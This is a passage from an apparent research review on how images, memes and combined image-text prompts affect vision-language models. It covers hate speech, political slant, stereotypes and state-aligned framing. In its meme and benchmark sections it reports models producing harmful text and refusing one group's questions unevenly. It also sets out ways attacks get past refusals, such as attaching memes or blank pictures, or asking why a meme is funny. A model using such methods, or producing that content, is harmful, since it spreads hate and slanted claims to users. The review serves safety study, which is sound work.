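The combined picture raised the rate by 44 percentage points for hate speech and 12 for lobbying. The odds also rose more for hate speech, 23-fold compared with 5.5-fold. But lobbying had only 15.7 points left to rise, and it rose by 79% of that amount, while hate speech rose by 46% of the amount it had left. Which category rose more depends on the scale, so I don't think we can tell from these rates which is more sensitive.

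The scoring rule also makes it hard to tell whether a picture made the output worse. For political questions, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if the model expressed no political opinions, typically by not answering. A rate of 97% therefore means that the model nearly always wrote something political, but it doesn't measure how slanted the writing was. Scoring the slant itself would solve this problem. In a hypothetical test, a model might comply with 196 of 200 requests for partisan captions both with and without the picture, while the average slant of those captions rose from 1.2 to 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The compliance rate would miss that change because it would be 98% in both cases.

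A lobbying rate near its ceiling can still fall, and the generated picture alone cut it by 10 points. The most likely reason is the change in the question's wording. When Liu and colleagues added a picture, they also removed the key phrase from the question and told the model to find it in the image. The generated pictures contained no written phrase, so the model may have lacked the information to identify what it was supposed to lobby for.

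This rewording affects every row of the table except the first. The picture conditions use different text from the text-only condition, so the 44-point rise for hate speech combines the effects of adding a picture and changing the question. Wang and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 points between the most and least effective ways of framing a request, while relevant pictures added only 8 to 13 points. A smaller test by Liu and colleagues gives more convincing evidence of the picture's effect. They paired harmful questions with either a relevant photograph or a random one, and the success rate for hate speech was about 2.3% with random photographs and much higher with relevant ones. LLaVA-1.5 is an old and weakly protected model, so none of these rates describes current systems.

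### When the text already states the harm

If a user asks in text for an insult to a religious group and attaches a photograph of its members, a model can refuse without looking at the photograph. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that most safety tests with pictures have this flaw. Its authors had a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, label the prompts in four benchmarks twice, once with the picture and once without. In one of them, SafeBench, the classifier marked 54.8% of the prompts as unsafe with their pictures, and 54.4% as unsafe both with and without them. The gap was under one point in all four benchmarks, so when the classifier marked a prompt as unsafe with its picture, it almost always did so from the text alone too.

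A model can therefore do well on such a benchmark by learning to refuse harmful text. Hu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on text examples alone, and its safety rate on SafeBench reached 96%. Its rate was only 14% on VLSBench, their own set of 2,241 prompts whose text is harmless without the picture. The best of their training methods that used pictures reached 35% on VLSBench. The set includes 269 prompts about hate but has no category for political slant.

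When the text is harmless, a picture has more room to make the answer worse, but the no-picture control is harder to interpret. "Tell readers what these people deserve" doesn't mean much without a photograph of the people, so removing the picture changes the request. Replacing it with an unrelated picture, such as a teapot, does too. A written description is a better substitute because it keeps most of the picture's meaning. Hu and colleagues tried this on 200 prompts. Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe answers to 16.0% of the prompts with pictures and 22.5% with descriptions, while InternVL2.5-8B gave safe answers to 17.0% with pictures and 11.5% with descriptions. With so few prompts, either difference could be due to chance.

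### Separate scores for refusal, harm and completion

A model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily produced anything harmful. It may describe the photograph, misread the question or write a bland caption. Liu and colleagues found that IDEFICS, an early open model, often stayed safe by giving irrelevant answers. A low rate of harmful responses would make IDEFICS look well trained, but it might become dangerous as soon as it got better at following instructions. The experiments in *A Blank Image* recorded refusals but didn't grade the answers for harm, so the paper treats a fall in refusals as an upper limit on what an attacker gains.

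The scoring rule that Chen and colleagues used, from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, combines refusal with the quality of the answer:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

Refusal is scored 0 or 1, while specificity and convincingness are each rated from 1 to 5. The result was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as a success. This score suits requests for dangerous instructions, where a vague answer is of little use, but it suits hate speech less well because a crude slur can do harm without being specific or convincing. For captions, it would be better to record separately whether the model refused, whether it did the task and how severe the answer was.

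Measuring task completion also helps to explain a null result. Wang and colleagues gave models some instructions as text and others as writing inside a picture, and the pictures produced fewer harmful answers (40.6% against 50.7%). Misreading explained only a little of this gap. After the researchers excluded misunderstood requests, the rates were 42.3% for pictures and 50.9% for text. In a paired study, a researcher who excludes an answer from one condition should also exclude its partner from the other, so that both conditions contain the same requests.

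The test should also include harmless requests, to show whether a picture makes the model worse at recognising harmful requests or just less likely to refuse any request. With the blank image, the LLaVA model that refused far fewer harmful requests also refused fewer harmless ones, down from 20.9% to 4.8%. Its ability to tell the two kinds apart, as measured by signal detection theory, hardly changed, so it had become less likely to refuse requests in general.

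### MLCommons' measure of resilience

MLCommons, an association that develops industry benchmarks for AI, applies the same idea of a difference to attacks in general. MLCommons defines a model's safety score as one minus the share of its answers that violate a safety standard. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, subtract the score under attack from the ordinary score and call the result the resilience gap:

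$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safety}_{\text{ordinary}} - \text{safety}_{\text{under attack}}$$

The test for vision-language models starts with 400 prompts that each combine a picture and a sentence. Known attacks are used to alter the prompts, and the same judge grades the responses to the original and altered versions. In a first trial with five open models, the average safety score fell 25.3 points, from 83.3% to 58.0%. The test also counts changes in both directions, like the 30 and 10 in the worked example, because an attack can confuse a model into giving a safer answer.

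The gap measures how well a model withstands the chosen attacks, whichever part of the prompt they alter. It doesn't measure the effect of pictures, because the ordinary prompts already contain them and there is no text-only baseline. Also, none of the five hazard categories is specifically about hate or politics.

Goel and colleagues also publish their judge's error rates, which makes it possible to work out how errors distort a difference. If the judge misses a share *m* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the rate it reports is *H*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *H*)*f*. Subtracting one condition from another gives

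$$\Delta H_{\text{reported}} = (1 - m - f)\,\Delta H_{\text{true}}$$

The picture judge had error rates of *m* = 5.5% and *f* = 9.0%, so a true difference of 20 points would appear as about 17. The text-only judge had error rates of 17.1% and 29.7%, so the same difference would appear as about 11. Both estimates hold only if the judge makes errors equally often in both conditions. Goel and colleagues measured the picture judge's errors only on unaltered prompts. If it makes more mistakes on attacked prompts, the reported gap could be too large or too small.

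### A study that would cover the whole range

MMJailBench is a good template for a study of outputs ranging from slanted captions to incitement. Wang and colleagues combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of relevant picture and two ways of delivering the instruction. This produced 16,320 prompts and let them change one factor while keeping the others fixed. Thirty of the aims concern hate and harassment, and 14 concern government decisions and politics. The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, but only a 4 or 5 counted as a success, which hides smaller changes.

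A study of amplification could give the model ordinary tasks, such as writing captions and short summaries, with text that is harmless on its own. It would need three groups of test pictures: political events, members of protected groups, and pictures that carry a hostile message. The model would receive each request in five versions: with no picture, a neutral picture from a rotating set, a closely matched picture, a written description of the test picture, and the test picture itself. The wording would otherwise stay the same. The study would also track refusals on a separate set of plainly harmful requests.

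Judges would record whether the model refused and whether it completed the task, then score political slant, incivility, political hostility and hostility to protected groups separately. For the political pictures, the main result would be the difference in slant between outputs for the test picture and outputs for its close match, which could show an effect even if the model already complied with nearly every request. For the other two groups of pictures, it would be the difference in mean severity. To measure escalation, judges would also need to grade each input.

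The judges shouldn't know which condition an answer came from, but they sometimes need to know what the picture showed to recognise implied hostility. Goel and colleagues give their judge a written description of the picture, partly because many models misunderstood the pictures. A description of a hateful placard might make a judge harsher towards an innocent caption. Grading a sample of answers with and without the description would measure any such bias.

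The main part of the study would produce 37,350 answers for each model, with 830 requests in each group, five conditions and three answers per condition. That is a little over twice as many as Wang and colleagues collected per model. If that is too expensive, the written description is the first condition to restrict, because it matters mainly for requests whose meaning depends on the picture.

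## Ordinary pictures that shift political framing and stereotypes

A photograph can be slanted without being altered. One photographer at the town hall might show families walking behind a banner, while another crops in on a man shouting at a police officer. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) reports that news outlets differ in the slant of their photographs of politicians.

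Framing also affects what models write. *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) compares pictures that focus on a subject with pictures that place it in a situation. Models stressed different attributes in the two cases, even when they recognised the subject correctly. Different pictures should get different descriptions, and a caption for the cropped photograph should mention the shouting. The concern is that a model might add stereotypes of its own or treat the photographer's angle as fact.

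### Describing a slant and adopting it

The caption "A man shouts at a police officer" describes the cropped photograph. "The tight crop makes the march look angry" points out the photograph's slant, while "Furious marchers confront police" repeats it by attributing one man's behaviour to everyone. A judge that looked only for charged words might mark down the caption about the crop, even though it would help a reader resist the slant.

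Researchers already use models to identify slant. Raza, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Reasoning about Bias in Multimodal Content*, define bias as directional framing, including how pictures are chosen, cropped and staged. They asked models whether news items with pictures were biased, and why. After seeing five examples, GPT-4o mini gave the expected label 77% of the time and a sound reason 71% of the time. Other models voted on the expected labels and people then reviewed them, so the first figure partly measures agreement between models. In *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025), a model reports whether a news picture portrays its main subject positively, negatively or neutrally, so an answer of "negatively" describes the picture and does not mean the model has taken a side.

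### Stereotypes in answers about news photographs

Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025), in *Bias in the Picture*, paired news pictures from mainstream outlets with open-ended questions, producing 1,343 pairs. They labelled the pictures for age, gender, race, occupation and sport. Fifteen models, mostly small open ones but also Google's Gemini 2.0, answered each question and gave a short rationale. GPT-4o, given the picture, question and answer, then scored the answer from 0 to 100 for bias and for faithfulness to the picture.

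Average bias ranged from 9.5 for Qwen2.5-VL to 19.6 for PaliGemma. On the rubric, scores of 10 to 29 indicate slight bias, with subtle and probably unintended wording, and only scores above 60 indicate clear prejudice. The typical answer was far from hate speech, though an average can hide a few very bad answers. Across the fifteen models, mean bias was highest for occupation (21), followed by gender (18) and age (17), and lower for sport (12) and race (9). The score for race may be low because developers have worked hardest on reducing racial bias, or just because the questions about race left less room for guessing.

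In the published scores, models that were more faithful to the picture tended to be more biased. Across all fifteen models, the correlation between faithfulness and bias works out at about +0.5. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was the most faithful (81.7) and had the second-highest bias score (17.1). An answer can be both faithful and biased, as in the caption "A nurse in blue scrubs reads an elderly man's chart". The scrubs, the man and the chart are all visible, but if the model wrote "nurse" only because the person is a woman, the caption contains a stereotype. "A person stands by a bed" would avoid the stereotype but tell the user very little. Narayanan and colleagues saw this trade-off in Qwen2.5-VL, which tended not to mention demographic traits and gave less informative answers.

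The bias scores are hard to interpret exactly because the rubric defines them both as a rating of how prejudiced the answer is and as the percentage of its opinions that are biased. A score of 15 could therefore mean that the whole answer is slightly slanted or that a small part of it is quite unfair. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that visual context systematically shifts what models write, but they report no text-only control, so their results don't show how much of the bias came from the pictures.

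### Politics, income and religion guessed from appearance

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VISBIAS*, compared direct questions about people with tasks that would reveal any assumptions indirectly. They collected 700 photographs, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. In the multiple-choice part of the direct test, models chose each person's income, education, political leaning and religion from a list.

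GPT-4o refused every time, and GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused at least 98.8% of the time. LLaVA-1.6, an open model, answered, guessing higher incomes for men than for women and assigning religion largely by ethnicity. Its guesses about political leaning also varied with race, but much less than its guesses about religion. When the researchers bypassed GPT-4V's refusals, it called people Christian regardless of their ethnicity. Giving everyone the same answer looks fair on a measure of differences between groups, but the answer must be wrong for many individuals.

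In one of the indirect tasks, models described each photograph 16 times, and Huang and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common for one group. Every model used "hijab" unusually often for Middle Eastern people. This is weak evidence of bias, because some of the women were presumably wearing one. Two models used "doctor" unusually often for men, which is stronger evidence because the set contained equal numbers of male and female doctors.

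In the other indirect task, the user gave the model a picture of a partly completed personal form and asked it to guess the missing entries. Huang and colleagues selected 370 strong associations between entries and had three people rate each one. The raters considered roughly three quarters of them at least moderately biased, such as the inference that an athlete is Christian. GPT-4o filled in the forms even though it had refused every multiple-choice question, so its refusal rate on those questions would make it look much safer than it was. However, because the form showed no face and the user had told the model to guess, this task reveals associations between words and provides little evidence about how a photograph changes an answer. The direct and indirect tests also used different measures, so it is hard to tell how much stronger the bias was in the indirect ones.

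Models can also treat groups unequally by refusing to answer questions about some of them. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked six models neutral questions about pictures on 19 topics, ten times each. They flagged a model when its answers were both unusually uniform and unlike those of the other models. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of questions about pictures of Asian people, which the other models answered normally. LLaVA-NeXT linked facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities. When Liao and colleagues replaced their generated pictures of people with real photographs, the number of flagged cases fell only slightly, from 73 to 66.

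The method flagged only 1.2% of all cases, but this is a poor estimate of how common bias is. The method detects outliers, so it would miss any stereotype that all six models shared.

### Protests, leaders and official narratives

Few studies directly test whether a photograph of a politician, party or protest changes a model's stance. *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (2025) notes that most methods for finding bias in images have not been applied to politics. Work on political pictures often uses models as measuring tools instead. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to identify candidates in Instagram stories. Such tools can be biased too. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that all but one of the models it tested underestimated emotional arousal in political videos more for men than for women. This gender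 bias could distort a study of speeches, but it isn't a political stance.

*VISTA* includes some ideological topics. Two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, gave uniformly favourable answers to neutral questions accompanied by pictures about feminism. The pictures for this topic were all synthetic. There was also no text-only control, so the models might have been just as favourable if the questions had named the subject without showing a picture.

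*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers asked nine small open models, seven of them Chinese, to describe 200 photographs of subjects such as the Hong Kong protests, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Chinese leaders. Two other models judged whether each answer showed "state-aligned framing", meaning that it advanced the government's official narrative against the documented record. An accurate description that agrees with officials doesn't count, so the rule separates description from endorsement, much as the captions of the shouting man do. The most common form of slant was substitution, such as calling a column of tanks a "military parade".

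For 52 of the subjects, Yang and colleagues also gave the models only the subject's name in text and asked them to introduce it. State-aligned framing appeared in 36.5% of those answers, compared with 9.8% when the models described the picture. The refusal rate was 25.0% with the name alone and 1.4% with the picture. At first sight, the photographs seem to have made the models more willing to answer and less slanted.

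Yang and colleagues are right to be cautious about that reading. A model may avoid slant simply because it doesn't recognise the activist and so has no official narrative to repeat. The tasks also differed, and describing what is visible calls for less political comment than introducing a person by name.

A further experiment supports the recognition explanation. The researchers reduced 14 well-known photographs to silhouettes and other simplified versions. The models still used state-aligned framing in 9 of 54 answers about the silhouette of a 1989 hunger strike, but in none about silhouettes of a cat and a child. For these models, a famous picture seems to call up a narrative learned from text, much as a name would. If so, models that recognise more people and events could show more slant in response to pictures.

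State-aligned framing also varied with the language of the prompt. Over the whole study, it appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones. All these rates are probably too low, because when Yang and colleagues checked a sample against the majority view of three human experts, each judge had caught fewer than half of the slanted answers.

### Pictures that persuade models

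Experiments on persuasion measure changes in position more directly. In *MMPersuade*, Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, play people with set backgrounds and goals. A scripted persuader argued with them over several turns, using text alone, text with a caption of a picture, or text with the picture itself. GPT-4o rated the models' agreement from 1 to 5.

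In the scenarios about beliefs and behaviour, which included political messaging, agreement averaged 3.2 across five persuasion strategies with text alone, 3.7 with captions and 3.9 with pictures. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from information that a caption could carry. For misinformation, when the persuader appealed to credibility, models gave the false answer an average probability of 0.078 both with text alone and with captions, but 0.125 with pictures. A picture that looks like evidence may persuade a model more than a description of it does.

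Qiu and colleagues generated these pictures to persuade, so they were not ordinary news photographs. They also adjusted the text to fit the pictures and had no control with neutral pictures. The scores for beliefs and behaviour pool politics with health, education and other topics, so they can't show how far a picture moves a model's political views.

In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had four models estimate whether a described social media user would share each of 500 political news items rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Adding each item's picture raised the sharing rate by 14.5% for false items and 5.3% for true ones. These are relative increases, so a rate of 40% for false items would become about 46%. The effect was strongest in Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o-mini and weakest in Claude 3 Haiku. A blank picture made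 no significant difference, which suggests that the pictures' content caused the increase.

A model that predicts more sharing when a story has a picture may be right about human behaviour without rating the story as more credible itself, since Plebe and colleagues cite studies in which photographs made claims seem truer to people. The result would still matter for a system that selects news by predicting what users will share, because it would promote false stories with pictures whether or not it rated them as true.

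Sometimes the presence of a picture affects a model's answer more than what the picture shows. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), adding an uninformative photograph of a face significantly changed models' decisions about criminal defendants. Control experiments indicated that the models were not relying on the contents of the photograph. Text can also outweigh a picture. In one case from *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a coherent but misleading story made almost all the tested models abandon the obvious answer about a moving train. A user's leading question might similarly make a model misinterpret a fair photograph of a protest.

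### When a shift in framing counts as harm

Some framing is unavoidable. A one-line caption leaves out nearly everything in the photograph, and even "Residents gather to oppose the new bypass" emphasises the residents and their cause over the traffic they are blocking. People also disagree about what pictures show. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports that findings about protest mobilisation depend on whether Democrats or Republicans, or men or women, label the images. A caption that seems neutral to one group may therefore seem slanted to another. A model designed to write captions acceptable to everyone might produce ones too vague for a newspaper to use, such as "People stand outside a building".

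All captions involve choices, so not every shift or omission should be treated as harm. In Yang and colleagues' study, 85% of all answers left out expected facts or got some wrong, and most of these failures were harmless omissions. But among the answers with factual failures, 57% of the state-aligned ones invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% of the others. The need to make choices doesn't excuse calling what the tanks were doing a "military parade", which is false, or guessing a stranger's religion from their face and presenting the guess as description.

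Harm also depends on what the user asked for. A reader who asks what is happening in a photograph, unlike a campaigner who requests a partisan caption, has no warning that the answer may be slanted. Even a mild slant could harm that reader if it always favoured the same side.

The hardest cases are captions that are accurate but one-sided. Comparing two photographs of a march that are identical except for the placards can help. If a model calls the marchers a mob when the placards oppose a bypass and a crowd when they support it, the need to choose some framing can't explain the difference.

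## Memes and hate symbols as prompts

A meme is a picture, usually with a short caption, that people copy, alter and pass on. Hateful memes often reuse a stock figure, such as a caricature of an ethnic group or a cartoon character that extremists have adopted. Regular viewers know who the target is, and what they are meant to think of that target, before reading any caption.

Hateful memes are convenient prompts because they can supply both the target and the stereotype. For example, someone who dislikes a group of marchers could upload a meme that caricatures the marchers' religion and ask a model for a leaflet slogan. The written request names no group and contains no insult. Unlike a news photograph, which may or may not lead a model towards hostility, the meme is already hostile. The model can decline to work with it, repeat its message or make the message worse.

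### Recognising the meme and recognising the hate

The slogan will reproduce the stereotype only if the model recognises that stereotype in the picture. *From Meme to Threat* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 39 hateful memes. Thirty-four came from five families that the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that tracks extremism, lists as hate symbols. The other five were so recent that they were probably not in the models' training data. Seven open models answered questions about what each meme showed, what it referred to and what feelings it conveyed, and three of the researchers rated the answers from 1 to 5. When the questions didn't name the meme, the models' average accuracy scores ranged from 3.7 to 4.1. Scores for the recent memes were only a little lower, so the models weren't just repeating memorised descriptions.

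Obscure symbols were harder to recognize. One model mistook a symbol based on a mass murderer's haircut for a white onion on a shield. When the prompt named the symbol, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's accuracy on this family of symbols rose from 3.2 to 4.3. The model evidently had information about the symbol but often failed to connect it with the picture.

None of the seven models refused any question, even when they understood what a meme said or its caption was openly violent. Answering isn't a fault in itself, since a moderator or a teacher might need the information. But some answers described antisemitic and racist memes as playful or satirical.

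Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found similar mistakes when they asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, to label memes as hateful or not and explain why. All four labelled a meme mocking a child with cancer as not hateful. They recognised the joke but not whom it mocked. GPT-4o mini labelled another meme hateful for the wrong reason, citing a harmless stock phrase and overlooking the racist part. Training can correct some of these errors. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) describes a model that read a meme mocking disability as "dark humor" but identified the stereotype after further training. A model that mistakes hate for ordinary humour is unlikely to refuse when a user asks for another joke like it.

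### Open hate speech, jokes and slogans

In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues asked four of the open models to write hate speech, a joke and a slogan based on each of 39 memes. The models were LLaVA and ShareGPT4V, each in a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers used simple one-line requests and collected 100 answers per meme, task and model, or 46,800 in total.

The 7B models refused 5% and 11% of the requests for hate speech, and the 13B models refused 27% and 28%. For jokes and slogans, the refusal rate was zero for every model and every family of memes. The true rates for hate speech are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only answers that opened with one particular apology. LLaVA-13B often pointed out the harm in the request, but that would not have counted as a refusal unless it apologised first.

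The researchers then scored the answers with Perspective, the toxicity classifier, and counted anything above 0.7 as toxic. By that measure, about 40% of the hate speech answers were toxic, compared with about 10% of the jokes and slogans. The 40% is very unlikely to be an average over all four models, because the 13B models' answers rarely scored above 0.7 and the 7B models would have needed a rate near 80% to make up for them. It probably describes the weaker 7B models, since LLaVA-7B also started at about 40%. LLaVA-7B's rate rose to just over 60% when the researchers searched for more effective wordings. The memes stayed the same, so the increase came from the wording alone.

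It is unclear how much the memes contributed to the original 40%, because every request came with a hateful meme and the experiment had no text-only or neutral-picture control. This matters less for jokes and slogans. Those requests name no group, so any hostility towards one has to come from the picture, as Ma and colleagues argue. But a weakly protected model might have complied with an open request for hate speech even without a picture.

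Differences between the memes give some evidence that the picture mattered there too. With the same simple wording, LLaVA-13B refused 41% of requests for hate speech based on the haircut symbol but only 3% of those based on another family, a cartoon figure with a moon for a head. Better understanding can't explain the extra refusals, because the haircut symbol was the family LLaVA-13B understood worst.

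### Harmful requests with and without a meme

*Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) included a text-only control. Its benchmark, MemeSafetyBench, has 50,430 items, each pairing a meme from a public collection with a request on a related theme. GPT-4o wrote the requests, of which 46,599 are harmful and 3,831 harmless. They spell out what the user wants, so they make sense without the meme, unlike a request for a slogan "based on this meme".

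All 14 open models in the study refused fewer harmful requests and gave more harmful answers when the prompt included a meme. Their average harmful response rate rose from 24% without a meme to 46% with one. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate rose from 31% to 75%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the safest model in both conditions, but its rate still rose from 1.9% to 8.8%, or from about 900 harmful answers to about 4,100 over the whole benchmark. Text-only tests would have badly underestimated how often this model gives harmful answers when a meme is included.

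With memes, the harmful response rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 30% to 70%, but the share of requests it completed rose only from 12% to 17%. A harmful response isn't always useful to the attacker, because it can endorse a hostile idea at length without including the forum post the user asked for.

Lee and colleagues also ran a smaller test comparing memes with the artificial pictures that most safety benchmarks use. Five models received 514 harmful requests with no picture, a picture of harmful text, a computer-generated harmful scene, the scene and text combined, or the meme. In a second version, the model first described the picture, then received the request in the next turn.

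| Picture | Refusal rate | Harmful response rate | Harmful response rate after describing the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 33.6% | – |
| Harmful text as a picture | 39.7% | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Generated scene | 33.2% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Generated scene and text | 31.3% | 54.2% | 46.5% |
| Meme | 26.3% | 59.0% | 47.0% |

The paper reports an average harmful response rate of 31.6% without a picture, but the rates it lists for the five models average 33.6%. Compared with the 33.6% average, memes added about 25 percentage points and the artificial pictures added between 15 and 21.

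Memes led the best artificial pictures by about 5 points, but that lead may have little to do with memes themselves. GPT-4o wrote each request based on a particular meme, whereas the artificial pictures were picked at random from the same broad category of harm. A request about one ethnic group might come with a meme about that group, while the artificial picture showed some other kind of hate. A fairer test would have used artificial pictures made for each request.

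### Was it the meme or just any picture?

MemeSafetyBench doesn't compare memes with neutral pictures, so some of the rise may come from attaching any picture, just as a blank image made one version of LLaVA-1.5 refuse less. The prompts with a meme were also worded slightly differently, because they told the model to answer in the context of that meme. These two differences could explain a good part of the rise, particularly for the older LLaVA models.

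In *Innocence in the Crossfire*, Nandi, Joshi and Chakraborty (2025) sent 100 harmful questions to three older open models along with neutral pictures of animals, birds and flowers, openly toxic pictures such as scenes of bloodshed, or hateful memes. They counted an answer as a successful attack if it contained no stock refusal phrase and a safety classifier marked it as unsafe.

| Model | Neutral picture | Meme | Openly toxic picture |
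|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21% | 36% | 39% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25% | 23% | 26% |

Nandi and colleagues conclude that memes can be as effective as openly toxic pictures at eliciting harmful answers, and the two were within 3 points of each other on all three models. But only LLaVA-1.5 gave clearly more harmful answers with a meme than with a neutral picture. On the other two models, neutral pictures of animals and flowers were about as effective as memes or toxic pictures.

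The questions in this experiment came from a separate collection of text, so a meme about one group might accompany a question about something else. The memes were therefore unlikely to supply a target or a stereotype. In MemeSafetyBench, the request and the meme share a theme, and the larger effect there may depend on that match. Researchers could test this by pairing each request in turn with its own meme, an unrelated hateful meme and a harmless one.

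### Results for hate and for politics

Requests for toxic language and hate speech make up 64% of the harmful items in MemeSafetyBench, so the overall rates mostly reflect that category. The category is broad enough to include requests for insults that would not be hate speech in the sense used here, such as a published example that asks for hostile comments about somebody's taste in music.

Lee and colleagues report that most models tended to refuse requests for toxic language but complied with requests for false or misleading information. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, must have answered most requests for toxic language, because it refused fewer than 10% of all harmful requests when they came with memes.

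The requests closest to politics are the 3,105 for false information, which ask for fake news or forged documents. In one case, LLaVA-1.6-13B refused a text-only request for a false article about the war in Ukraine with invented eyewitnesses, but wrote it when a meme was attached. No category covers partisan slant without false claims, so the benchmark can't show whether a political meme would make an ordinary caption more one-sided.

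### Several turns and larger models

Most models gave fewer harmful responses when they described the meme first. Across the 14 models, the harmful response rate averaged 37% when the request came in the second turn and 46% when it came with the meme. Qwen2.5-VL-3B dropped from 70% to 44%, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly changed. One possible reason is that the description turns the meme's content into text, on which models have had more safety training. But the second-turn request was also worded differently, and there was no two-turn condition without a picture for comparison. The first turn was also harmless, and an attacker who used earlier turns to lead up to the harmful request might get the opposite result.

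Larger models were also generally safer. In the InternVL2.5 family, the harmful response rate with memes fell from 45% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 16% for the 38-billion-parameter model. The increase that came with the meme didn't shrink steadily with size, though. It was 17 percentage points for the 1B model, 21 for the 8B and 9 for the 38B.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, larger models were safer when asked openly for hate speech but almost no safer when asked for jokes and slogans. The two studies are consistent if larger models are better at spotting harm that the user states in words, as in every harmful request in MemeSafetyBench, but no better at spotting harm that only the meme contains. This explanation is tentative because the joke test compared only two model sizes, and developers may train the larger models in a family differently.

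### Asking why a meme is funny

A user can also draw out hostile text by asking a model to explain a meme. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Erol, Padhi and colleagues (2025) tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on thousands of hateful memes and memes about US politics, aiming to cover the range from subtle political bias to overt hate speech. In one type of prompt, the user claims to find the meme funny and asks the model why. Between 6.6% and 11.1% of the answers to this prompt were toxic, depending on the model.

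Another type of prompt paired a meme with an unfinished sentence from RealToxicityPrompts and asked the model to complete it. Fuyu-8B gave toxic answers 8.7% of the time and Qwen-VL-Chat 21.5%, with the other models in between. Prompts that told the model to play an aggressive extremist, or to ignore its rules, drew less toxic text than either this type or the innocent-sounding question about humour.

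Some of that text may have been reasonable. It is hard to explain a hateful joke without repeating part of it, and Perspective tends to over-flag replies that criticise hate. Erol and colleagues also counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic, while Ma and colleagues used 0.7, so the two studies' similar rates for jokes aren't really comparable. Every prompt also contained a picture, which is a particular problem for the unfinished sentences because the original RealToxicityPrompts test uses text alone to draw out toxic continuations.

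The measure also left out the subtler harms that the study set out to cover. Perspective scored the answers for toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks. Some of the hostility was political, since politicians and partisan conflict were one of the main themes in the toxic answers. But an answer that politely adopted a meme's partisan message would have scored as harmless on all six.

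### Subtle requests compared with open ones

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, asking directly for hate speech was the most effective way to get toxic text from the 7B models. LLaVA-7B refused few of these requests, and its answers were toxic about four times as often as its jokes and slogans. With the 13B models, asking for jokes or slogans seems to work better. These models rarely wrote highly toxic text when asked directly for hate speech, but their jokes and slogans were toxic about as often as those of the smaller models, at close to 10%. Better safety training may therefore push attackers towards requests that sound harmless. However, the tested models are old and weakly protected, and Ma and colleagues left out GPT-4V because it usually refused to discuss the memes at all.

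It is less certain that the jokes were milder. Jokes often convey contempt for a group without rude words, and Perspective tends to miss such hate. Some of the 90% that passed as non-toxic may have been hateful, so the gap in severity between the two kinds of request could be smaller than the scores suggest.

None of these experiments graded the memes and the answers on the same scale, so they also can't show that the answers were more harmful than the memes. The models can clearly turn a few pictures into a large supply of new text, and a filter that looks for known phrases would miss much of it because each answer is worded differently.

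## Harmless words and pictures that combine into a harmful message

Suppose someone writes "Our councillors discuss the bypass" beneath a photograph of sheep. The sentence and the photograph are each harmless, but together they insult the council. A filter that checks them separately would pass both. This insult is mild, but the same method can combine a harmless sentence and a harmless photograph into hate speech against a religious minority.

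A hateful meme is hostile even without an accompanying request, so a good enough image classifier could in principle detect it. When words and a picture are hostile only in combination, a model has to work out what a reader would conclude from seeing both.

### How well models read pictures and words together

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 8,187 pairs of a real photograph and a sentence, across 15 categories of harm. Annotators graded each sentence and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe, and one of the researchers graded the photographs. Only 17 of the 27 possible combinations of sentence, photograph and pair grades occurred. For example, no photograph made a clearly unsafe sentence safe. The categories include hate speech (345 pairs) and discrimination (393), but none covers political slant.

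The researchers asked 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade the pairs, and reported results by pattern for five of them. Accuracy reached 90% or more when one part alone made the danger clear, but fell to between 20% and 55% when the photograph and the sentence were each safe and only the combination was unsafe. Random guessing among the three grades would score 33%, so the lowest result was worse than chance.

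The drop is too large to be chance, but the 20% and 55% figures are rough. The published agreement statistics imply that only about 42 pairs had this pattern, and with so few pairs, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

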